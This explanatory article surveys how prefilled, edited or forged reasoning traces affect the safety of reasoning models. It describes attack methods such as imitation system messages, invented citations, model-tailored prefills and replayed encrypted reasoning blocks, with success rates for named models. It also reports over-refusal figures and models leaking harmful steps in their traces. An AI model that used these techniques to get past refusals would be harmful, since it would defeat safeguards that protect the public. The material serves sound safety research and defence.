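# Safety of reasoning models under prefilled or edited reasoning traces

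## What is a reasoning trace, and what does it mean to prefill or edit one?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. This intermediate text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. For a mathematics problem, the trace may contain many attempted steps, checks and corrections, while the final answer is a single line. For a dangerous request, the model often writes out in the trace whether it should help. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking versions of Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all reasoning models. A reasoning model produces its final answer from both the request and the trace, so a person who can write into the trace can change the answer without changing the request.

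Ordinary language models can also reason step by step when prompted to. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) define a reasoning model as one that was trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, or that learned from the outputs of such a model. In reinforcement learning, the model samples many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. Learning from another model's outputs usually means supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example texts until it tends to reproduce them.

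### One sequence of tokens

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the output, then

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

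In the formula, the next token's probabilities depend only on the earlier tokens and their order, so they are the same whether the model generated those tokens or a person typed them in.

The text a model receives usually includes more than a request. It can also contain system instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, web pages and the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that all of this reaches the model as one continuous sequence. Role tags are special tokens that label each part of the sequence as system, user, tool, reasoning or answer. Developers also intend the tags to determine how much authority each part has. For example, the model should treat text under a tool tag as information, never as instructions.

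OpenAI's documentation for harmony, the text format of its gpt-oss models, gives an example in which a user asks what 2 + 2 is. The model first writes a message in a channel called "analysis", noting that this is simple arithmetic and that it should provide the answer. It then writes that 2 + 2 = 4 in a second message, in a channel called "final". The analysis message is the reasoning trace and the final message is the final answer. Apart from their tags, they are the same kind of text, and the same model produced both in one run. OpenAI advises developers not to show the analysis channel to users, because it did not train that channel to the same safety standards as the final one.

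A trace can also carry over from one run to the next. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to pass it back in if the model stopped to call a tool, such as a web search, because the model needs that reasoning to continue. The trace the model outputs before each tool call therefore becomes part of its input afterward.

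### What a prefill replaces

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, write the output of a reasoning model as a pair, y = (trace, answer). The model draws a trace, then draws an answer given the request and that trace. The probability of any particular answer is therefore an average over all the traces that the model might have written:

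P(answer | x) = Σ P(trace | x) × P(answer | x, trace), summed over all traces

A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's own output, which the model then continues. In normal generation the model draws its first k tokens itself. With a prefill, somebody else fixes them as z₁, …, zₖ, and the model starts drawing only at position k + 1:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, z₁, …, zₖ)

The model generates the next token based on both the request and the planted text, written P(next token | request, planted text). Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) use this definition in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, a study of models whose parameters anyone can download and run. The model's parameters and the request do not change.

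Planted text can go at the start of the final answer, which is the only option if the model writes no trace. An attacker who does this typically writes a first sentence that sounds like agreement. With a reasoning model, the planted text can instead go at the start of the trace. The output then consists of the planted reasoning, the model's continuation of it, and the final answer. The model may object to the planted reasoning and return to sound reasoning and an appropriate answer, which is called recovery.

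Engineers also use "prefill" in an unrelated sense, for the stage in which a model processes its prompt before generating anything. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) uses the word this way, so its "end of prefill" is the moment before the first output token.

### Three kinds of tampering

A **prefilled trace** is the case just described, with the planted text inside the reasoning. Peng and colleagues took the first 200 words of one model's trace and had other models continue it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted much shorter passages. They asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and added a reason to the trace for leaving out a name that the model otherwise almost always included. A counter-aligned prefill is one where the planted reasoning points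 toward the wrong behaviour, meaning compliance for a harmful request or refusal for a harmless one.

An **edited trace** is one that someone has changed, replaced, shortened or deleted before the model goes on. Von Recum and colleagues began with traces in which a model had correctly solved a problem in mathematics, science or logic. They cut each trace at a chosen point, between 10% and 90% of its length, changed the reasoning step at the cut, threw away the rest and let the same model resume. They tried seven changes:

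- two that should do no harm (a step from another model, a paraphrase of the whole trace so far)
- two kinds of noise (random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia)
- three meant to mislead (a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, the opening of a trace about something else)

In another test, Peng and colleagues supplied the entire trace, so the model wrote only the final answer.

At the other extreme, the trace is empty. *ZeroThink*, a technique described in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), forces the output to begin with the opening and closing reasoning tags and no text between them. This is technically also a prefill, so the boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. "Tampering" refers to who wrote the trace and does not imply a hostile motive. *SafeChain* (2025), for example, used emptied traces as a safety measure and reported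 that they gave the safest answers from DeepSeek-R1 models of the generation methods it compared.

An attacker who cannot write into the model's output can instead use **forged reasoning**, which is text that looks like the model's reasoning, placed in a prompt, a document or a stored memory. Ye and colleagues automated this by having a helper model write a false trace in the target model's style for each harmful request. They then delivered the trace inside a user message or a tool's output. In the formula, the forgery is part of x, and the model samples every token of y itself. The role tags around the forgery still correctly label it as user text or tool output.

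Whether that label makes a difference needs to be tested. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put the same hint in several places. The model attributed leaving out a name to the user's wishes when the hint was in the user's prompt, but wrote as though the choice had been its own when the hint was in the trace. Ye and colleagues report that a good enough imitation of the model's reasoning style can blur this difference.

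### An invented example

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that a model receives only harmful requests. It writes a cautious trace 98% of the time, and after a cautious trace it refuses 99.5% of the time. The other 2% of the time it writes a trace that approves the request, and then it refuses only 20% of the time. Its overall refusal rate is

0.98 × 0.995 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.9751 + 0.0040 = 0.9791

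or 97.9%. Now somebody plants an approving trace in every run. The 98% and the 2% drop out of the calculation, because the model no longer chooses which trace to write, and the refusal rate is 20%. The model used to answer about two harmful requests in a hundred. It now answers eighty.

A model's ordinary refusal rate is a poor guide to how it behaves after someone tampers with its reasoning trace. This model rarely writes approving traces itself, so a test with 313 requests would turn up only about six. Its overall refusal rate would be 99.5% if it always refused after an approving trace, and 97.5% if it never did.

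The example is simplified. For one request and one exact trace, the refusal rate is the same whoever wrote the trace, but averages over many requests can differ. A real model might write approving traces mostly for borderline requests, so it could refuse a blatant request more often than the example's 20% when the same kind of trace is planted. A planted trace can also be one that the model would almost never write. Researchers can measure the effect of a trace by fixing its text and counting refusals across many sampled answers. Ri and colleagues did this with partial traces that the models had written themselves. They sampled eight traces per request, cut them off at several lengths, sampled eight final answers from each cut and recorded the share that were refusals.

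### Training to refuse, and scoring the result

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can do it by supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusals, or by reinforcement learning with a reward for refusing. Struppek and colleagues observe that it often works by making refusal tokens very probable immediately after a harmful request, and a prefill of the final answer occupies those same positions. According to Peng and colleagues, reinforcement learning commonly rewards only the final response, so a model may get little practice at noticing when the reasoning in its trace has gone wrong.

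Researchers need labels for thousands of answers, so they usually use a judge model, which is another language model or a classifier that labels each answer as harmful or safe. The safety score is the share of responses to harmful requests that the judge labels safe. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack produces output the judge labels harmful. If each request gets one answer and both metrics use the same judge, they add up to 100%.

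They differ when the attacker has several tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version of attack success rate that counts a request as a success if any of up to K answers passes the judge. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, or about 60% for p = 1% and 90 tries. Struppek and colleagues gave their attacker 115 prefills per request (23 strategies in five variants), so for a fair comparison they also sent every request 115 times with no prefill. By the same formula, the invented model above, which answers 2.1% of harmful requests on a single try, has about a 91% chance of answering at least once in 115 tries without a prefill. A high success rate for an attack means little unless we know how many attempts were allowed and what success rate the same number of plain requests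 would have had.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data. A judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes, while a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 selected answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

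Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score, so studies of refusal usually report the over-refusal rate as well. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 models, after training on direct refusals, refused 35.2% and 39.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test for over-refusal.

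StrongREJECT is one of two sets of harmful requests often used in work on tampered traces. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It has 313 requests in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. Its scoring rule gives a refusal zero and any other answer the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing it is. Many studies use the requests without the rule. Peng and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o judge each final answer as safe or unsafe, so their results on StrongREJECT are safety scores rather than StrongREJECT scores.

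Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built *ClearHarm*, a smaller and narrower set, because they considered many requests in older sets ambiguous or open to legitimate uses. For example, one StrongREJECT item asks for a program that posts hate speech automatically, and without the word "hate" any model could properly answer it. To avoid such cases, they had a language model draft 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, each intended to be useful only for doing harm. They found harmful answers harder to obtain on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, so attack success rates on the two sets are not directly comparable.

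## Who is in a position to write into a model's reasoning?

Who can write into a model's reasoning depends mostly on who runs the model. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can write any part of its reasoning trace. A developer who uses a model through a provider's API can write only what the API accepts, and Anthropic narrowed this considerably during 2026. Someone using a chat product can normally write only the user messages.

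### Open weights

Anyone who runs an open-weights model also controls the software that assembles its token sequence, including the role tags. They can start the reasoning trace with their own text, or stop the model partway, change a sentence and let it resume. Signing the reasoning would not prevent this, because they would also run the program that checks the signature and could remove the check.

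Companies that host open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, have the same control and decide how much of it to give customers. Struppek and colleagues found that open-weight models are widely vulnerable to prefill attacks. Developers of closed models also have this control, because their staff can run the models without going through the public interface.

### Prefilling a hosted model

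Closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini run on servers that their providers or cloud partners control. Developers' programs send requests to these models through an API. Each request contains a list of messages, each labeled as coming from the user or the assistant (the model). According to Anthropic, a request to a Claude model that supports prefill can end with an assistant message, and the model's response continues from where that message ends.

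Developers used prefilling mainly to control the form of the output. According to Anthropic's 2025 guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve the model's performance. If a developer prefilled an opening brace, for example, the model skipped the introductory sentence and went straight to JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. Prefills also helped keep the model in character during role-play.

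In October 2025, Anthropic allowed prefilling only when extended thinking, its name for the reasoning mode, was off. Developers could therefore write the start of an answer, but not the start of a reasoning trace.

Anthropic then withdrew prefilling, starting with Claude 4.6 (the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 is dated February 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a request that ends with an assistant message returns an error on Claude 4.6 and all later models, even when thinking is off. Earlier models still accept prefills when thinking is off.

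In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic justifies removing prefill by saying that models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of it are unnecessary. The explanation doesn't mention attacks, but the former uses listed there include steering around unnecessary refusals. Developers were therefore already using the effect that attackers want, since an opening that gets a model past a mistaken refusal may also get it past a correct one.

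Anthropic suggests a replacement for each former use of prefilling. Developers who need a fixed format can use structured outputs, a feature that forces the response to follow a given schema. Those who want to skip an introduction can say so in the system prompt. To resume an interrupted response, they can quote its last words in a user message and ask the model to continue, which puts the model's own text under a user tag. Developers can also still write assistant messages earlier in the conversation, including answers the model never gave, but they can't write the beginning of its next response.

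The change broke some software. In a forum post titled *Bug: All Claude models fail with HTTP 400*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that sessions with Claude 4.6 models ran normally for several turns and then crashed with the prefill error. The user suspected that the tool was placing an assistant message last.

Other providers have different rules. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, report that as of July 2026 every Gemini model they tested accepted a prefilled visible answer, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. They name no OpenAI model among those that did. DeepSeek's API accepts a thinking model's earlier reasoning as ordinary text, without a signature like Anthropic's, so a developer could edit it before sending it back. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone willing to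 run them could edit their reasoning even if the API were stricter.

### What a signature protects

When a hosted model needs its earlier reasoning after a tool call, the provider can either store that reasoning on its own servers or send it to the developer, who returns it with the next request. Sending it to the developer avoids the storage and suits customers who don't want the provider to retain their data, but the developer might then read or change the trace.

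Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore return the reasoning in encrypted form. The readable text in a Claude reasoning block is at most a summary written by a different model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the full reasoning is in an encrypted field called the signature, which the server decrypts to rebuild the trace. On many models the readable field is empty by default, and the server ignores anything a developer types into it. OpenAI's Responses API offers encrypted reasoning content as an option.

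According to Panfilov and colleagues, the encryption hides the reasoning from competitors, limits exposure of harmful content, stops users from altering the reasoning to steer the model, and lets the provider avoid storing the trace.

The protection against changes usually comes from a message authentication code, a short tag computed from a text and a secret key. Suppose that c is the encrypted reasoning and k is a key that only the provider has. The provider sends the developer c together with

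t = MAC(k, c)

When a block comes back, the server recomputes the tag from the c it received and rejects the block if the result differs from t. Changing even one character of c changes the expected tag, and the developer cannot compute the new tag without k, so nobody outside the company can write new reasoning and pass it off as the model's.

The formula contains nothing about the conversation, though. An unchanged pair (c, t) passes the same test in a different conversation, or under another customer's account, if the server there uses the same key. To prevent this, the provider can include the context in the calculation:

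t = MAC(k, c, context)

Here "context" could be an account number plus a fingerprint of the system instructions and all earlier messages. The tag then fails if someone moves the block. These formulas show the general principle, since no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme by July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues. In 2025, Anthropic described the signature as verifying that Claude had generated the block, which can still be true after the block is moved to another conversation.

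### Genuine reasoning in the wrong place

The cryptographer Matthew Green tested this in May 2026 and described the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Whenever he changed any of the encrypted data in a block from OpenAI or Anthropic, the server returned an error. When he sent an old block back unchanged, the server accepted it, even in a new session under a different account. OpenAI's servers also accepted blocks from other OpenAI models, but this worked less well with the Claude models. Green inferred that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.

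An accepted block might still have no effect on the model, so Green looked for signs that the model was reading it and usually found none. In one case, he took a block from a session that had reasoned about a social security number and sent it to a new session on another account, where GPT-5.5 produced the same number unprompted. This shows that reasoning from one conversation could influence an answer in another, but not that the influence was strong or easy to direct. When Green had told models to keep some data out of their output, they mostly continued to withhold it after he moved the block.

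Green also warned that if a chat product built on these APIs does not filter its input properly, a member of the public might be able to insert a reasoning block into the conversation. Normally only the developer can do this.

Green reported the replays to both companies, along with a separate finding that the length of the hidden reasoning can leak secrets. By his account, OpenAI said the report was not reproducible, and the scripts he then sent arrived too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in either finding, but might change its documentation to warn application developers. Green thought this was fair, except that it relied on application developers. He still recommended that providers stop blocks from working across sessions or accounts, though he could not say exactly what harm this would prevent.

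Panfilov and colleagues found more serious consequences in August. Encrypted blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could be reused across sessions and users, and often across models from the same provider. An attacker could therefore insert authentic reasoning into a context it did not come from, or expose hidden reasoning. In a blog post named after the paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Willison (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that all the providers acknowledged their report and that the same attacks then stopped working.

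Anthropic has published its own changes in detail. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the first of them to 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Earlier models cannot read that model's reasoning blocks, and for new accounts the server also checks that nothing before a block has changed. Anthropic later extended the conversation check to more models and added a check on the account. With the prefill rules included, access to Claude now looks like this:

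| Claude models | Prefilled answer | Block tied to its conversation | Block tied to its account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and earlier | Accepted with thinking off | No | No |
| 4.6 to 5 | Rejected | No | No |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Rejected | For accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | For accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Rejected | For all accounts | Yes |

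For the conversation check, the server compares the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message with what was there when the model wrote the block. By default, a mismatch produces an error. A developer can have the server drop the affected blocks instead, and the model then answers without seeing them. If a block comes from an unlinked account, the server drops it and lets the request continue.

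Anthropic gives two reasons for the conversation check, only the second of which concerns tampering. *Preserved thinking*, a notice to customers, presents the check as a defence against illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. In its September documentation, Anthropic also says that reasoning written under one set of instructions should not be replayable under another, possibly adversarial set.

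Outside a tool call, the checks still let a developer omit all the reasoning from earlier turns or remove blocks from the start of the history. Removing a block from the middle invalidates every block after it, because each block records the one before it. A developer can therefore make these models continue without their old reasoning, but cannot substitute different reasoning. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, enforcement of the conversation check on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

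This also causes problems for honest developers. Many programs put the current time in the system prompt, add a reminder and delete it a turn later, or summarize old messages to save space while keeping recent ones. Each of these edits can now invalidate reasoning blocks. Anthropic offers substitutes, such as adding new system messages at the end of the conversation, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. Dropping the blocks is easier, but it can significantly increase the number of tokens the model generates.

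### Closing the interface or training the model

A provider can stop people from planting reasoning, or train the model to give a safe answer despite planted reasoning. For a harmful request, the two measures act on different parts of the same product:

P(harmful answer from a planted trace) = P(the trace gets in) × P(harmful answer | the trace is in)

Closing the interface lowers the first factor. The hypothetical model from the previous section answered 80% of harmful requests when someone planted an approving trace, and about 2% otherwise. If its provider rejected every planted trace, the rate would return to about 2% without retraining. Training lowers the second factor, but usually not to zero, so an attacker who can try many times can still succeed.

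For a hosted model, closing the interface is therefore the more dependable measure against direct writing into the trace, provided that the check covers enough. The signatures that Green tested worked as designed but still let genuine reasoning move between accounts. Closing the interface also removes prefill as a way to control format, though structured outputs cover much of the same need. Providers that close it still have reason to train the model, because forged reasoning can arrive in an ordinary prompt or document without special access, and because the model's own reasoning can lead to a bad answer.

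Anyone who decides to plant a trace in an open-weights model can do so, so the first factor is 1. A downloaded model has no equivalent of Anthropic's error messages and account checks, and the developer cannot add them after releasing the weights. The developer can train the model before release, but someone with the weights can retrain it to weaken its refusals. That takes more work than writing a few sentences into a trace.

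## How much does a planted trace change what the model produces?

A planted trace can make a model that normally refuses nearly every harmful request answer nearly all of them, but the size of the effect varies widely between models. It also depends on the planted text, the number of attempts, and how researchers count responses with a harmful trace but a final refusal.

### Two hundred words from another model

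Peng and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled test. They used five models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, and one model with different training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. (The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.)

Each model first answered the 313 StrongREJECT requests normally. The researchers then took the first 200 words of the traces written by Qwen-1.5B, the least safe model, and made every model continue from them. They did the same with the traces of Qwen-32B, the safest of the five DeepSeek models. GPT-4o judged the final answers, which gave these safety scores, in percent:

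| Model | No prefill | Trace from Qwen-1.5B | Trace from Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen-1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

A small model with weak safety training produced these traces in response to harmful requests. Nobody wrote them as attacks, so a deliberate attacker could probably do more damage.

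The runs in which Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-32B continued from their own traces serve as a control. Their scores changed by only 0.7 and 2.2 points, so prefilling has little effect by itself, and the larger changes come from the content of the planted reasoning.

Chance could explain some of the small differences. With 313 requests, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is larger than the 14B model's gain of 1.6 points from the Qwen-32B traces. The falls of 13 to 37 points in the DeepSeek models are too large to be explained by chance. Peng and colleagues measured the 14B model again over three runs and got 68.69% without a prefill and 49.20% with the Qwen-1.5B traces, close to the first result.

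They summarize the table as an average fall of 36.4% and an average rise of 91.7%. Both are averages of relative changes, which means that each model's change is first divided by its own starting score. For the fall, the four DeepSeek models other than Qwen-1.5B give

(42.2% + 22.1% + 29.8% + 51.3%) / 4 ≈ 36.4%

For the rise, the four other than Qwen-32B give

(264.9% + 76.9% + 23.2% + 2.3%) / 4 ≈ 91.8%

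which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Nearly three quarters of that total comes from Qwen-1.5B, whose score rose from 14.01% to 51.12%. A gain of 37 points looks enormous when the starting score is 14. The other three models average a rise of 34%. In percentage points, the average fall was 21.3 and the average rise 19.9, so the safer traces helped about as much as the less safe ones hurt.

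Qwen-32B was the safest of the DeepSeek models without a prefill, but its score fell the furthest with one. It scored 35% when continuing from the Qwen-1.5B traces, below the 8B and 14B models on the same traces. That was still much better than Qwen-1.5B's 13%, so what a model writes after the planted text also affects its score.

Even traces from Qwen-32B made Qwen3-4B less safe, with its safety falling from 95.21% to 84.35%. Qwen-32B is safer than the other DeepSeek models, but on its own it still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the requests. A planted trace can therefore make a model less safe without being especially unsafe itself. It may only need to be more permissive than the trace the model would have written.

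A second test, on harmless requests from XSTest, supports this interpretation. Qwen-32B's traces raised Qwen3-4B's helpfulness score from 84.0% to 93.2%, while Qwen3-4B's traces lowered Qwen-32B's from 97.2% to 88.0%. Qwen-32B's traces therefore made Qwen3-4B better at answering harmless requests but worse at refusing harmful ones. This suggests that the traces changed the model's general willingness to help more than its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

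The effect also appears in mathematics but is smaller. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, traces from Qwen-1.5B lowered the accuracy of the other DeepSeek models by 3.6 points on average. Qwen-1.5B solves 77.8% of these problems on its own, compared with 89.8% for Qwen-32B, so its mathematical reasoning is much less flawed than its reasoning about harmful requests. Traces from Qwen-32B raised Qwen-1.5B's accuracy to 91.2%, although some of them may have contained part of the solution.

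### What an attacker can get with many attempts

Struppek and colleagues at the research institute FAR.AI tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models to find out how much a determined attacker could obtain. Only some of the models write a reasoning trace. The prefills included statements of agreement, invented scholarly citations, imitation system messages and false claims that the model had already agreed to help. An "abliterated" model, whose parameters had been edited to remove its refusals, wrote most of the prefills to fit each request. Short programs produced three of the kinds by garbling some of these prefills.

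Each request had 115 prefills, with five variants of each kind. For reasoning models, the main test put the prefill at the start of the trace. The main set of requests was ClearHarm.

Two judge models scored every response. The first gave it up to 5 points for how much it would help someone carry out the harmful request, and the second labeled it harmful or not. An attack counted as successful only if the first judge gave the response at least 4 points and the second labeled it harmful. Neither judge saw the planted text, so they scored only what the model wrote after it.

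Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if variant v of strategy a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. With N requests, the study's two attack success rates are

any strategy = (1/N) Σ over r of [max over a and v of S(r, a, v)]

best strategy = max over a of {(1/N) Σ over r of [max over v of S(r, a, v)]}

The any-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 prefills works. For the best-strategy rate, the attacker has to use the same strategy on every request but can try five variants of it. Suppose there are two requests, and one strategy works only on the first and another only on the second. The any-strategy rate is then 100% and the best-strategy rate is 50%. The best-strategy rate slightly overstates the attacker's success, because the researchers picked the best strategy after seeing the results.

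To get a plain-request figure comparable to the best-strategy rate, the researchers divided the 115 attempts without a prefill into 23 groups of five and took the group with the most successes. The results on ClearHarm, in percent, were:

| Model | Plain, best group of 5 | Prefill, best strategy | Plain, any of 115 | Prefill, any of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
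| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 91.6 | 8.9 | 100.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 16.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.9 | 81.6 | 65.9 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | 1.1 | 43.0 | 1.7 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct (no trace) | 5.6 | 87.2 | 7.3 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct (no trace) | 23.5 | 91.1 | 67.0 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (no trace) | 44.1 | 88.3 | 81.0 | 96.6 |

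DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful output for 83% of requests within 115 attempts without prefills, so a patient attacker hardly needs them. Prefills mainly reduce the number of attempts needed to five. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave harmful output for only 9% of requests in 115 attempts without prefills, but for all of them with prefills. Qwen3-Next Thinking refused even more consistently than Kimi-K2-Thinking without a prefill and was much more resistant with one. These results support the earlier point that ordinary refusal rates are a poor guide to behavior under tampering.

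Results on StrongREJECT were similar, and Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 41.9% for the best strategy and 79.6% for any strategy. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful output for 21.7% of the plain StrongREJECT requests, compared with 83.2% on ClearHarm. ClearHarm's creators found it harder to get harmful answers on their set, but this was not true for DeepSeek-R1.

Success rates depended heavily on the content of the prefill. Across six of the most recent large models, imitation system messages succeeded on an average of 73.7% of requests, invented citations on 67.5%, and openings that began a set of instructions on 67.3%. A general statement of agreement succeeded on only 19.6%, or 47.1% if it also named what the user had asked for. Garbled text mostly failed. Testing only a generic agreement could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

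#### Larger models are not reliably safer

Struppek and colleagues found that larger models were not generally more resistant to prefilling. With all 115 prefills available, the success rate was between 96.6% and 98.3% for every Llama 3 Instruct model from 1B to 405B, and between 95.0% and 99.4% for every model in the DeepSeek-R1 family.

These rates are so close to 100% that a modest benefit from size might not show. Best-strategy rates are lower, so a benefit would be easier to see. In the Qwen3 family, they fell from 81.6% for the 0.6B model to 55.3% for the 14B model, but rose again to 81.6% for the 32B model. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the largest was the most vulnerable by both measures, with a best-strategy rate of 43.0%, against 25.7% for the 4B model. The researchers think that training matters more than size. The two Qwen3-Next models fit this view, since they are the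 same size but have best-strategy rates of 32.4% and 87.2%.

#### Prefills made for one model

The researchers did not tailor the 23 strategies to any particular model. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, they also wrote a prefill that imitated how the model reasons about whether a request is harmful. This prefill succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best generic strategy.

Closing the trace right after the planted text made the model go directly to its final answer and raised the success rate to 83.8%, more than all 23 generic strategies achieved together. The model's own continuation of the trace had evidently been preventing many harmful responses.

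Closing the trace helps the attacker against some models but not others. In another test, the researchers closed the trace first and put the generic prefills at the start of the final answer. The best strategy's success rate rose from 55.3% to 89.4% against Qwen3-14B but fell from 96.1% to 66.5% against DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models in the newer Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next series largely ignored a closing tag placed before the prefill and kept reasoning.

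A successful prefill also doesn't guarantee output as good as an attacker could get by other means. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to compare successful prefill responses with responses from abliterated versions of the same models. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, GPT-5.2 rated the abliterated model's response better in 92.2% of cases. With the tailored prefills, it rated the prefill response better in 28.5% of cases. The researchers did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct, because that would have required sensitive expertise.

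### The same text in the prompt and in the output

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of persuasive text depends on where an attacker puts it. They put the same words in two places, using 32 open-weight models from 13 families and about 22,000 prompts from five sets, including StrongREJECT.

For each harmful request, Qwen3-14B wrote a short passage that read like the start of a reasoning trace and treated the request as a task to complete. A stronger version added fixed phrases of approval and confidence before and after this passage. The researchers placed each version either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's output, changing only its position relative to the role tags.

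Imitation reasoning placed at the end of the user's message raised the average attack success rate by only 2.8 percentage points for models that were reasoning and 5.0 points for models answering directly. At the start of the output, it raised the rate by 34.6 and 41.4 points. Position therefore mattered far more than wording. However, the passages imitated reasoning in general rather than any one model's style, so a closer imitation in the prompt might have a larger effect.

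The figure of 34.6 points measures the effect of a planted trace. The study's best-known figure, a 3.4-fold average increase, comes from tests in which models answered directly and the planted text was at the start of the final answer, so it doesn't measure that effect.

Li and colleagues report results for nine reasoning models on SorryBench, a set of 9,236 harmful prompts that includes 20 jailbreak methods (ways of wording a request to get past refusals). Moving the stronger passage from the prompt to the trace raised the share of harmful traces from 6.7% to 26.0% and the share of harmful final answers from 8.5% to 16.6%. Under a planted trace, the share of responses in which the trace, the final answer or both were harmful ranged from 10.5% for Qwen3-Next Thinking to 43.8% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

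These rates are much lower than those in the FAR.AI study, probably in part because the attacker had fewer attempts. Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful output for 10.5% of requests when the attacker had one passage, 32.4% with five variants of the best strategy and 75.4% with all 115 prefills. The first figure comes from different requests and a different judging method, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two.

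Li and colleagues also tried the attack on commercial models from late 2025, through the providers' interfaces. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.8% to 83.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. For DeepSeek V3.2, it rose from 1.7% to 59.6% through an interface that lets developers write the start of a reply. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%, even though the model accepted prefills, so its training or other safeguards must have stopped most of the attacks.

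GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%, which is harder to interpret. The researchers sent it the planted text in the same message format they used for Claude, but a provider's server can treat such a message as an earlier turn and have the model begin a new reply. If that happened here, the result may not measure how the model would respond to a real prefill.

### When the trace is harmful and the final answer is a refusal

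Many reasoning models write harmful content in the trace and then refuse in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues found this was common in successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. The harmful part was usually well organized, often as numbered steps or working code, so they counted the attack as a success. Peng and colleagues judged only the final answer, so they would count the same response as safe.

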